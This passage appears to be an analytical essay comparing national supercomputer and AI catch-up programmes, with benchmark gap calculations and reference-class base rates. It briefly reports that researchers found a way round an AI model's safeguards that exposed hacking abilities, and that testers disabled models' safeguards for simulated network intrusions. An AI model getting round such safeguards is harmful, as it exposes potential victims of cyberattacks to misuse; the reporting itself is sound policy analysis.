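China's first supercomputer, Yinhe-1, came from the National University of Defense Technology in 1983 and was slower than the seven-year-old Cray-1. The university's later Tianhe machines used mostly American chips joined by a Chinese network. Tianhe-2 had 32,000 Intel processors and 48,000 Intel accelerators, and in June 2013 it led the TOP500 list with nearly twice the speed of the American Titan. China was then one of the world's strongest buyers, and in November 2015, 108 of its 109 listed systems ran on American processors.

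The university planned to upgrade Tianhe-2 with newer Intel accelerators. In 2015 the US Commerce Department refused Intel an export licence, saying that Chinese centres were using such machines for nuclear weapons research. The university then designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and the upgraded machine entered the list at 61 petaflops in 2018, about three years later than planned.

A different Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, had already taken first place in June 2016. It reached 93 petaflops on Chinese processors, nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed. Work on it must have begun before the ban, although people often describe it as China's response. The ban came only fourteen months earlier, which is too short a time to design a processor and build a machine with 40,960 nodes. A smaller Sunway machine with Chinese chips had also ranked fourteenth in 2011. The ban removed the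 main alternative to Chinese processors and gave the government a stronger reason to pay for work that was already under way.

TaihuLight did much worse on HPCG, a benchmark that depends more on how quickly a machine can fetch data from memory. It reached 0.37 petaflops, 0.3% of its peak. The K computer scored higher, although its Linpack speed was only about a ninth of TaihuLight's.

LineShine, in Shenzhen, has less of this weakness. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) dates the start of its hardware development to 2023. In June 2026 LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops, 22% more than El Capitan, the American leader, and also took first place on HPCG. However, it uses 42% more electricity than El Capitan and is less than half as fast (7.9 exaflops against 16.7) on a benchmark of the low-precision arithmetic that AI relies on. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026)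 attributes the slower result to LineShine's lack of dedicated accelerators.

Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* describes the processors as domestically designed, although they use an instruction set from the British company Arm. Nobody has confirmed who made them. Tom's Hardware relays an analyst's view that Huawei designed them, and suggests that SMIC most likely made them with its 7-nanometre process because China cannot use the leading foreign factories.

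The table compares each machine with the fastest other computer of its time. Speeds before 1993 are theoretical peaks, and later ones are Linpack results.

| Machine | Year | Speed | Fastest other machine | Ratio | Main processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC SX-2 (Japan) | 1985 | 1.3 gigaflops | Cray-2, 1.9 | 0.7 | Domestic |
| Elbrus-2 (Soviet Union) | 1985 | about 0.125 gigaflops | Cray-2, 1.9 | 0.07 | Domestic |
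| Suprenum (West Germany) | 1990 | 5 gigaflops | NEC SX-3, 22 | 0.2 | American |
| PARAM 8000 (India) | 1991 | 1 gigaflop | NEC SX-3, 22 | 0.05 | British |
| Earth Simulator (Japan) | 2002 | 35.9 teraflops | ASCI White, 7.2 | 5.0 | Domestic |
| K computer (Japan) | 2011 | 10.5 petaflops | Tianhe-1A, 2.6 | 4.1 | Domestic |
| Tianhe-2 (China) | 2013 | 33.9 petaflops | Titan, 17.6 | 1.9 | American |
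| Sunway TaihuLight (China) | 2016 | 93 petaflops | Tianhe-2, 33.9 | 2.7 | Domestic |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 2020 | 442 petaflops | Summit, 149 | 3.0 | Domestic |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 2025 | 1.0 exaflops | El Capitan, 1.8 | 0.6 | American |
| LineShine (China) | 2026 | 2.2 exaflops | El Capitan, 1.8 | 1.2 | Domestic |

### Europe's processor

The European Union has separate bodies for buying fast supercomputers and for building its own, and has done far better at buying. EuroHPC, a joint programme of the EU and its member states founded in 2018, paid for part of JUPITER and three other machines in the June 2026 top twenty. All four use American processors.

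The European Processor Initiative, which began the same year, is meant to supply an alternative. Its first product, Rhea1, comes from the French company SiPearl and should run a smaller section of JUPITER. SiPearl sent the design for manufacture in 2025, several years late. Rhea1 would make Europe less dependent on American chips, but Europe would still rely on foreign suppliers because the chip uses Arm's processor cores and a Taiwanese factory.

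### Whether the opening has closed

States that are allowed to buy American chips can still use them to build fast supercomputers, as they could in the 1990s. Switzerland has the tenth-fastest listed machine and Britain the thirteenth. But prices have risen, and Britain shelved an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh in 2024 before reinstating it the next year. Most leading machines also now need accelerators, which only a few companies sell, because ordinary processors are no longer fast enough.

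Export controls have largely closed off the option of building a supercomputer from foreign parts for the states they target. In 1988 India could get round a refusal to sell it a supercomputer because the United States controlled whole computers while the parts were on open sale. Since October 2022, American rules have also barred exports of chips for any Chinese supercomputer above 100 petaflops that fits within a set volume. China could respond because it had been designing processors for more than a decade.

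### The count

The count of owners covers ten government programmes that bought or commissioned large machines. Eight reached the top twenty. The three not yet mentioned are Russia's Lomonosov (twelfth in 2009), Saudi Arabia's Shaheen II (seventh in 2015) and South Korea's Nurion (eleventh in 2018). The count of builders covers programmes to design a national supercomputer. These count as successes only if a machine with domestically designed processors reached the top twenty or, before the list existed, a comparable speed. India and West Germany count as attempts to build because they wanted a home-built machine, although both bought the processors. A dash means the programme had no such aim.

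| Programme | Owned a top-twenty machine | Built one with its own processors |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | Yes |
| Europe: EuroHPC and the processor initiative | Yes | Open |
| Britain | Yes | – |
| Russia | Yes | – |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | – |
| South Korea | Yes | – |
| Switzerland | Yes | – |
| India | No | No |
| Soviet Union | No | No |
| West Germany: Suprenum | – | No |

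Eight of ten programmes owned such a machine (80%, interval 44% to 97%), and two of five built one (40%, interval 5% to 85%). The rule of succession gives a new programme a 75% chance of owning one and a 43% chance of building one. Both successful builders were still at the frontier ten years later. China only just qualified, because LineShine took first place exactly ten years after TaihuLight.

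| How the attempts are counted | Owned | Built |
|---|---|---|
| Main list | 8 / 10 (80%) | 2 / 5 (40%) |
| Tata's private machine counted for India | 9 / 10 (90%) | 2 / 5 (40%) |
| Germany, France and Spain added for machines they owned before EuroHPC | 11 / 13 (85%) | 2 / 5 (40%) |
| Only builders that designed their own processors | 8 / 10 (80%) | 2 / 3 (67%) |
| Fifth Generation project added as a failure | 8 / 10 (80%) | 2 / 6 (33%) |
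| Domestic manufacture of the processor also required | 8 / 10 (80%) | 1 / 5 (20%) |

The last row counts only Japan, which made the K computer's chips itself. China is left out because the maker of its chips is unconfirmed. With so few cases, a gap as large as 80% against 40% would arise by chance about 17% of the time, according to Fisher's test. That figure is rough because several states are on both lists.

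Fewer states try to build supercomputers than to buy them, which is better evidence of how much harder building is. A buyer shares the cost of designing a processor with every other customer. If a design costs $500 million, a company that sells five million processors adds $100 to the price of each. LineShine has 45,360 processors, so the same design would add about $11,000 to each if nobody else bought them. A builder also has to adapt software that others wrote for American chips and pay for a new design every few years. Japan and China accepted those costs for decades, Japan to keep its computer industry and China because it expected the United States to stop selling.

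## National AI programmes so far

A government that wants its own frontier AI usually starts by buying American chips, as most supercomputer owners do. It then has to train a model on them and keep replacing that model, because the leading developers release better ones every few months. Most national AI programmes are less than four years old, and none has finished. Those outside China have so far been given large budgets, ordered chips and produced some working models that are well behind the best.

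### Who is at the frontier

Private American companies lead frontier AI in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmark results into one score, and every model that has set a record on it since 2023 came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. In November 2026 Epoch reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score yet, 174. A week later it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score.

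Governments have spent little on AI compared with private investors. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. European public contracts came to about $3.7 billion over the same period.

Epoch AI calculates that Chinese companies have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. Epoch AI's September 2026 scores support the view that China has several companies with strong models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, Alibaba's best model 156.4 and DeepSeek's 155.2. Kimi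 K3 was marginally ahead of Google's best listed model (157.1) but behind Anthropic's (162.5) and OpenAI's (161.7). According to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model that strong until early 2027.

### Turning points into months

A gap of five points means little until it is converted into time. Since September 2024 the top score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year, which gives a simple rule:

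months behind = 12 × (gap in points) / 14

On the September scores, Kimi K3 was 5.2 points, or a little over four months, behind Claude Fable 5. The best model from any third country was Mistral Medium 3.5, from the French company Mistral. It scored 142.5, 20 points and about 17 months behind.

Other ways of measuring the lag put Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind the American frontier. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 and came out on 16 July 2026, 5.3 months after an American model scored 156.2 on 5 February and 4.4 months after another scored 158.6 on 5 March. The commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that measuring from the first date overstates the gap and measuring from the second understates it, and prefers to compare smooth trend lines. Epoch's trend line crossed 157.3 around 10 February, about five months before Kimi K3's release.

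| Model | Released | Score | Points behind the top in September | At 14 points a year | Behind the trend line at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (China) | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4 months | 5 months |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (France) | April 2026 | 142.5 | 20.0 | 17 months | 15 months |

Converting points to months at 14 points a year is only approximate. Kimi K3's score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, or two months. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be seven months. The actual lag was probably shorter partly because the top score rose faster than usual in early 2026.

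A single index can also hide large differences between skills. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 ranked first among tested models for website design code, judged by human preference. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%. In a simulated break-in to a company network, run by British and American government testers, it completed the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times, although the testers had switched off those models' safeguards.

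Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, almost 17 points above Kimi K3, which amounts to a 14-month lag by the same rule. That figure is unfair to China because it compares a July model with a November one. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which in October ranked fourth on a different index, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model (박종진, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). But a latecomer has to release a better model every few months to keep its place. If Mistral had released nothing better since April, its lag would have grown to 27 months.

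A generation in AI has no agreed length, so the count below uses one year, or 14 points. On the September scores, China's best model is within that limit and Mistral's is outside it. A six-month limit would give the same result.

### How much of China's rise is the state's work

In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. It has since put public money into chips, data centres, research and AI companies, which meets the definition of a catch-up programme. But the companies that brought China close to the frontier raised most of their money privately. A hedge fund started DeepSeek, and Moonshot's investors include Alibaba. Zhipu relied more on the state, with funds owned by several city governments investing more than a billion yuan in it in 2025. Zhipu's best model scored 152.0 in September, five points below Moonshot's Kimi K3. This is weak evidence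 because it comes from one company, but direct state investment does not seem to separate the leading Chinese developers from the others.

The Chinese government may have helped more by protecting the home market. A chatbot needs official approval before the Chinese public can use it, and the leading American companies do not offer their models there. Chinese developers therefore compete at home mainly with each other. The semiconductor count includes South Korea's programme although the chipmakers paid for their own factories, so for consistency the main list of AI programmes includes China. A second success rate leaves it out.

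In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites analysts who think distillation only partly explains the narrowing gap and who point to how efficiently these companies use scarce computing power. In November, Reuters quoted an American official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

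The dates partly support the second view. Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for only about eighteen days when Kimi K3 came out, because the US government had it withdrawn for most of June. Its outputs could have shaped only the last stage of Kimi K3's training, although older American models had been available for much longer. Copying also does not easily explain why Kimi K3 came first in website design.

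The dispute matters for any other latecomer. If China's progress came mainly from distillation, a follower can stay close only while the leaders let it use their models, and the leaders are trying to stop distillation. If it came mainly from efficiency, other countries could in principle do the same, provided they have engineers as good as China's.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Governments had worried for years about losing access to American AI before it happened in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the episode. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted certain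 trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and on 1 July Fable returned to foreign users with tighter safeguards.

According to Fortune, the order came after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards that exposed its hacking abilities. The order gave allies no special protection. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

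Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States never cut its allies off from GPS, but Europe built Galileo in case it did. They think assurances about AI are even harder to believe, because private companies own the models and owe duties to shareholders as well as to their government.

### What the national programmes have produced

All six programmes in the table have public funding and a stated aim. Epoch's September list includes no models from South Korea, Saudi Arabia, India or Japan, so the results for those countries are less precise.

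| Programme | Money | Chips | Target | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: national foundation model project | About 530 billion won ($380 million) | Up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s for one team's model | 95% of the leading models' performance | Working models, far behind the leaders |
| UAE: Falcon | $148 billion on all AI since 2024 | Up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s for Falcon-180B | World leadership in AI by 2031 | 14 points behind GPT-4 in 2023 |
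| Saudi Arabia: HUMAIN | Over $100 billion planned | 2,200 megawatts of data centres planned | Large-scale computing and Arabic models | Arabic models in use |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | About 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) | More than 38,000, shared among developers | Models for Indian languages and public services | Two model families launched in 2026 |
| Japan | About 1 trillion yen ($6.4 billion) planned for a domestic model | Subsidised computing time for developers | A domestic fallback | Working models |
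| European Union: gigafactories | About €30 billion planned | About 100,000 per site | Seven large computing centres | Still planned |

South Korea has the clearest target, which is to reach 95% of the leading models' performance. Its science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to eliminate some at each stage. It dropped two in January 2026, including Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver had reused a component of a Chinese model. Whether a model meets the target depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3 would meet it on website design but would score less than half as much as the leaders on the hardest mathematics.

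SK Telecom leads one of the surviving teams, which trained a model called A.X K1 with 519 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, the team used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days, or at most 2.7 million chip-hours. Colossus 2, a computing centre that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI runs, has some 550,000 newer chips and could do that much work in about five hours. SK Telecom published the model for anyone to use. CNAS did not find out how much public money went into it.

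The UAE started earlier. Its state-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-180B, which it trained on chips rented from Amazon, in September 2023. The model scored 111.7 on Epoch's index, about the same as the free version of ChatGPT at the time and 14 points below GPT-4. The frontier was then rising by only about 6 points a year, so the gap amounted to more than two years of progress. Falcon 2, a much smaller model, scored 109.1 in May 2024, when the leading models scored near 128. Most of the UAE's money has since gone elsewhere. It agreed with the United States to build a five-gigawatt data centre campus, and OpenAI is to be a main user. In return, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

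Saudi Arabia set up HUMAIN in 2025 under its sovereign wealth fund, and has a similar arrangement with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion, so 2.2 gigawatts would cost almost $90 billion, which fits the announced budget. That much power could run well over a million chips. HUMAIN could therefore own one of the largest computing centres outside the United States and China without having a frontier model. Its Arabic models serve a market the leading developers have partly neglected, but nothing published suggests they compete with those developers elsewhere.

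India and Japan aim lower. India's mission lets developers rent chips at subsidised prices. In February 2026 it presented Param2, built by a university group, and models from the company Sarvam. Woodward and Rogoyski say that India judges its programme by whether the models are useful at home, not by whether they match the frontier. Japan has paid for computing time for its developers since 2024. In late 2025 the press reported a plan to support a new company, co-founded by SoftBank, that would build a much larger domestic model.

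The European Union is at the earliest stage. It first planned four or five gigafactories of about 100,000 chips each. According to Xinhua, the president of the European Commission said in November 2026 that there would be seven, for about €30 billion. That is about €4.3 billion each, in line with Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of three to five billion dollars for 100,000 chips. At the original size, all seven would have about 700,000 chips. Colossus 2 already has most of that number and is due to reach a million. Industrial electricity also costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States.

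### Why a year behind is much cheaper than level

Woodward and Rogoyski cite two opposing trends. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a reduction of about 2.8-fold a year.

This year's best model cost about 3.5 times as much to train as last year's, and reproducing last year's model now takes about 1/2.8 of the computing it took then. A country that accepts being a year behind therefore needs about a tenth of the leaders' training budget (1/3.5 × 1/2.8). This estimate leaves out failed experiments and researchers' pay, which are a large part of the real cost.

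By this arithmetic, South Korea's budget should be enough for a model about a year behind the frontier, since estimates put the cost of a leading training programme in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. But South Korea's models are further behind than that. Mistral has raised far more money, yet its best model in September was 17 months behind. Something other than the cost of the final run must be holding latecomers back. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the leading laboratories' accumulated know-how, "which money alone does not buy".

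### How dependent the programmes are

A CNAS index tracks every government-backed AI project outside the United States and China that CNAS can verify. The August 2026 edition covers 184 projects in 67 countries. Of these projects, 63% have a foreign partner, down from about 70% when the index first appeared in April. Four-fifths of the partnerships involve an American company, and Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS argues that national data centres reduce reliance on American cloud companies but increase reliance on American chipmakers. The index's spending totals are less reliable because they mix announced spending with money already spent.

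Most countries that want a national model adapt a foreign open-weight one, usually American. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 21 projects that trained a model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024, and judges that all of them lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Small models can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's models.

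Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country except the United States and China can realistically build frontier AI independently, and that even those two depend on others, for example on Taiwan for chipmaking. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly holds that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, though a group of them could keep some freedom of choice. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that almost every country relies on American or Chinese suppliers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that many projects lack clear funding and technical expertise.

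These four judgements rest on much the same evidence, so they are not independent confirmations. The index scores are a better check, and they support the same conclusion, since no third country was within a year of the leaders in September.

By contrast, Bego (2026) argues in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure the...*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that four trends could open the AI race to more competitors: governments are buying more AI for defence, technology companies are working more closely with their own states, more countries want AI that they control, and investors are increasingly worried that AI companies are overvalued. These trends could fragment the industry, making it hard for one or two countries to dominate.

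Defence contracts could give smaller developers steady customers, as military orders did for the early chip industry. A fall in share prices would hurt the American leaders, some of which borrow far more than they earn, but it would probably also leave their challengers short of funding. Much of Bego's argument is about who sells and uses AI, and a country can win a good share of that business with models a year or two old.

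Since April 2026, more new projects have had no disclosed foreign partner, as Bego would expect. But the top score on Epoch's index rose by about 12 points between late April and early November, roughly 1.6 times its usual pace, which made the frontier harder to reach.

Whether a lag matters depends on the technology as well as the country. Winter-Levy's paper proposes that governments ask how fast the frontier is moving and how much better the best models are than cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the difference is large, the United States can restrict access and has reason to, so a country does best to control something that the leaders need. If progress is slow and the difference is small, a country can buy or download the models it needs. Good open-weight models from China make the second case more likely, but China could stop releasing them and the United States could restrict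 their use.

### The count

A programme reached the capability if it trained its own general-purpose model, and reached the frontier if a model came within 14 points of the top score. Ten years have not yet passed for any programme, so the third grade is undecided for all of them. The list excludes Switzerland because Apertus was never meant to match the leaders, and Mistral because it is a private company.

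| Programme | Trained its own model | Reached the frontier | Stayed ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes | Open |
| South Korea | Yes | Open | Open |
| UAE | Yes | Open | Open |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Open | Open |
| India | Yes | Open | Open |
| Japan | Yes | Open | Open |
| European Union: gigafactories | Open | Open | Open |

All six programmes with a known result trained a model (95% confidence interval for the success rate 54% to 100%), and the rule of succession gives a new programme an 88% chance of doing so. This is an easy standard to meet, since A.X K1 was trained with only modest computing power.

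China's AI programme is the only one with a settled result at the frontier. Leaving out open cases, as in the other classes, gives a success rate of one in one, which is useless as a forecast. Counting every open case as a failure gives a deliberately pessimistic rate.

| How the attempts are counted | Reached the frontier | Rule of succession | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open cases left out | 1 / 1 (100%) | 67% | 3% to 100% |
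| Open cases assumed to fail | 1 / 7 (14%) | 22% | under 1% to 58% |
| The same, with China left out | 0 / 6 (0%) | 13% | 0% to 46% |
| The same, with only the three that aimed to match or lead the world's best (China, South Korea, UAE) | 1 / 3 (33%) | 40% | 1% to 91% |

These attempts are also far from independent, because every programme on the list outside China relies mainly on Nvidia's chips. A single American decision could stall all of them.

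## Which past technology frontier AI resembles most

A single settled result is not enough to give a base rate for national AI programmes, so a forecaster has to use the rate for an older technology. That rate depends heavily on the technology chosen. Two of ten latecomers came near the leaders in satellite launches, while eight of ten programmes owned one of the world's fastest supercomputers.

The table compares the five older classes with frontier AI on six traits that could affect a latecomer's chances of catching up. Most entries are judgements, because nobody has measured these traits on a common scale.

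| Trait | Nuclear weapons | Space launch | Airliners | Chips | Supercomputers | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Fixed | Fixed for orbit, moving for cheap launch | Moves slowly | Moves fast | Moves fast | Moves fast |
| Scarce input that others can deny | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Engines and guidance, in part | Engines | Lithography machines | Processors | AI chips |
| Cost of entry | No clear trend | Steady for orbit, rising for reusable rockets | Rises slowly | Rises with each generation | Rises | Rises very fast |
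| How cheaply knowledge copies | Physics cheaply, engineering slowly | Slowly | Slowly, though parts are on sale | Slowly, mostly from willing partners | Cheaply for machines, slowly for processors | Cheaply for a finished model, slowly for the next one |
| Main buyer | The state | The state, and a world market for cheap launch | World market | World market | States and public laboratories | World market |
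| Main builder | The state | The state, lately also private firms | State and private firms | Private firms with state help | Private firms and state institutes | Private firms |

Chips resemble frontier AI on every trait compared here except how knowledge is copied. Supercomputers share a frontier that keeps moving, a scarce input and rising costs, while nuclear weapons share only the scarce input.

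Counting matches treats all six traits as equally important, which they probably are not. The historical record cannot show which traits matter most, because there are more traits than classes and several traits occur together. For example, the two classes whose targets move fast also have clearly rising costs. Any argument that frontier AI resembles a particular class therefore needs a reason why the trait they share would affect success.

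### One case, many classes

South Korea's AI programme can be classed as a state technology project, a software project or a venture by an American ally. Past success rates differ between these classes, so the estimate of its chances depends on which one is chosen. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* shows how much the choice of comparison can change the base rate. For the study, six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy considered whether a government-led project would build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that an American developer gets there by 2035. They also received data on 35 past American innovations. Advanced AI fits five descriptions in that data, but the government had led 23% of past AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies,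 57% of technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 63% of ambitious scientific projects and 78% of very expensive ones.

Giving the five classes equal weight produced a 59% forecast, with a 90% range of 21% to 88%. The participants' own average was 34%. They made their first forecasts before seeing the data, and neither the data nor the discussion changed their forecasts much.

An earlier and rougher estimate addressed whether the US government would control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It used 27.5 innovations since 1886, with some counted as fractions. Of these, 7.7 were classed as government-controlled, a naive rate of 28%. The rate was 35% for innovations during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% for those in peacetime. If the cases are rounded to whole numbers, a gap at least that large would arise by chance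 about 30% of the time.

Critics objected to the coding as well as the small numbers. The aeroplane scored zero for government control because the Wright brothers worked privately, although aircraft makers worked largely for the government during the Second World War. The decoding of the human genome also scored zero, although the US government started the Human Genome Project and paid for much of it. The list included both nanotechnology, which is a whole field, and a single experiment on a virus. The forecaster replied that the labels were reasonable approximations and that nobody knows which stage of AGI development will be the crucial one.

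The aeroplane objection is the most serious, because the answer depends on which stage we code. Counts of successful catch-up have the same weakness. For example, China has reached the frontier in chips if flash memory counts, but has fallen behind if only logic chips count.

### Nuclear weapons: denial and a decisive threshold

The case for using nuclear weapons as the reference class depends on leading states being able to deny a latecomer one essential input, and on some level of the technology giving a decisive advantage to whoever reaches it.

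AI does have such an input in advanced chips, which only a few companies can make and which depend on one Dutch supplier of lithography machines. But chipmakers sell AI chips by the million, whereas there is very little civilian trade in weapons-grade uranium. In a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that nuclear technology has visible facilities and few other uses, while military and civilian AI are often the same system. Checking compliance with an AI ban would therefore require access to a state's military and economic secrets.

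The amount of fissile material needed for a simple bomb changes little from year to year, but the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls by almost two-thirds a year if it halves every eight months. A chip embargo that keeps a state from reaching that quality today will therefore work for only a few years unless the leaders keep tightening it. An embargo is more effective against a state that wants the best model, because the computing used for frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

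Whether AI has a decisive threshold is much less certain. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes two extreme cases: AI could improve gradually as developers spend more, or its capabilities could jump abruptly, so that even a small lead could be decisive. The paper illustrates a jump with a military plan that looks attractive for ten moves and fails on the eleventh. A side whose AI can look eleven moves ahead can lure an opponent whose AI can look only ten ahead into following that plan. The extra move is decisive only because the opponent lacks it, so the value of crossing even an abrupt threshold can depend on whether the opponent has crossed it too.

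James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts that AGI would end nuclear deterrence. He thinks AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's arsenal in one strike, or block every missile, because nobody could test such a system realistically and the defender could use decoys and disconnected computers. If he is right, a nuclear-armed state that lags in AI keeps its main protection. His argument is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons.

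The bomb is a fixed target for states trying to catch up, because it protects its owner even when rivals have more and better ones. A level of AI that was decisive only for the first state to reach it would be different, because that state could use its lead to stop everyone else. Past success rates would then be a poor guide to a latecomer's chances. Pruet and colleagues point out that a state expecting this outcome has a reason to attack the leader's AI programme before it succeeds. In the nuclear cases, by contrast, stronger states attacked latecomers.

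### Space launch: a capability that stays useful

A rocket that could put a weather satellite into orbit in 1980 could still do so today. Many uses of AI are similar. The model that the Swiss canton of Ticino uses to translate confidential documents does not get worse when an American company releases a better one.

However, a capability can stay useful without being worth building at home. Britain gave up its own rocket because American launches were cheaper. Open-weight models are an even cheaper alternative to building AI at home, since anyone can download them. France kept building rockets because the United States would launch a Franco-German satellite only on restrictive terms. The withdrawal of Anthropic's best models in June 2026 gave governments a similar reason to want their own AI, but a weaker one, because nobody can switch off a model that a government has already downloaded.

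Space launch programmes have also had both kinds of target. Eleven of fifteen reached orbit, but few could compete once the aim became frequent, cheap launches. A government can cite the orbital success rate only if it would be content with the AI equivalent of reaching orbit.

### Chips: a moving frontier and compounding costs

Both premises of the chip comparison hold for AI, and AI's frontier is harder to keep up with. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build. If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year, a government that starts building one today will open it when the best models are about 29 points better than now, which is more than Mistral trailed the frontier by in September.

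Costs also grow much faster in frontier AI than in chipmaking. The estimated cost of a large chip factory rose from about $16 billion at 5 nanometres to $28 billion at 2 nanometres five years later, or about 12% a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model grows 3.5-fold a year. Five more years at that pace would multiply the cost by about 500, so growth will probably slow, but it would have to fall to about 12% a year to match that of chip factories.

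Staying slightly behind the leaders saves a much larger share of the cost in AI than in chips. A 3-nanometre chip factory costs about $20 billion, and staying one generation behind saves less than a third. In AI, reproducing last year's best model costs a small fraction of what it costs to train this year's. Judging by the chip record may therefore underestimate a country's chances of coming within a year of the leaders in AI and overestimate its chances of drawing level with them. But most national AI programmes have not taken advantage of these lower costs, and the know-how they lack may be as hard to acquire as it was in chips.

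### Airliners and supercomputers: markets and bought parts

Comac sells few aircraft, so its fixed costs per aircraft are high. The same applies to AI. If a model costs $500 million to train, the training cost per user is $500 with a million users and 50 cents with a billion. A developer with only a small home market needs subsidies or protection, as most latecomers in aviation did.

Frontier AI is unlike airliners in how easily customers can switch suppliers. An airline commits to a maker for decades, whereas many AI users can change models within days. This helps a newcomer with a good product, but customers will also leave quickly if its next model is late.

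Supercomputers are the better comparison for a state that plans to buy its hardware. Most states that bought one of the fastest machines succeeded, while few could build one from their own processors. Buying AI chips is similar, but the buyer still has to train a model on them.

Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, describe companies that now offer governments a whole "sovereign" AI system, including data centres, cloud services and language models. They compare this with the oil concessions of the twentieth century, under which foreign companies controlled production on a host country's land. They accept that the comparison is imperfect, since oil companies extracted a resource, whereas AI companies offer to supply one. They recommend measuring how much technology the seller actually transfers. Romania's licence to build British jets shows why this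 matters, because it gave the Romanian factory no authority to change the design.

### When to use fixed-target rates

If some level of AI is valuable whatever rivals have, the right starting point is the success rates for fixed targets, such as a first bomb or a first satellite. If AI's value depends on being level with the best, the relevant rates for a latecomer are those for moving frontiers, which are lower, especially for staying at the frontier.

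Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, provide a model that shows why both can happen at once. The performance *p* of an AI model depends on the money *i* invested in computing:

p = f(i)

Chips and training methods improve over time, so the same money buys more performance. As a result, more states and companies can afford a given level of performance (the access effect). Every investor can also train a better model with the same budget (the performance effect), so the largest investors keep reaching new capabilities first.

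The cost of training AI to a fixed level of performance has fallen, as older systems show. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

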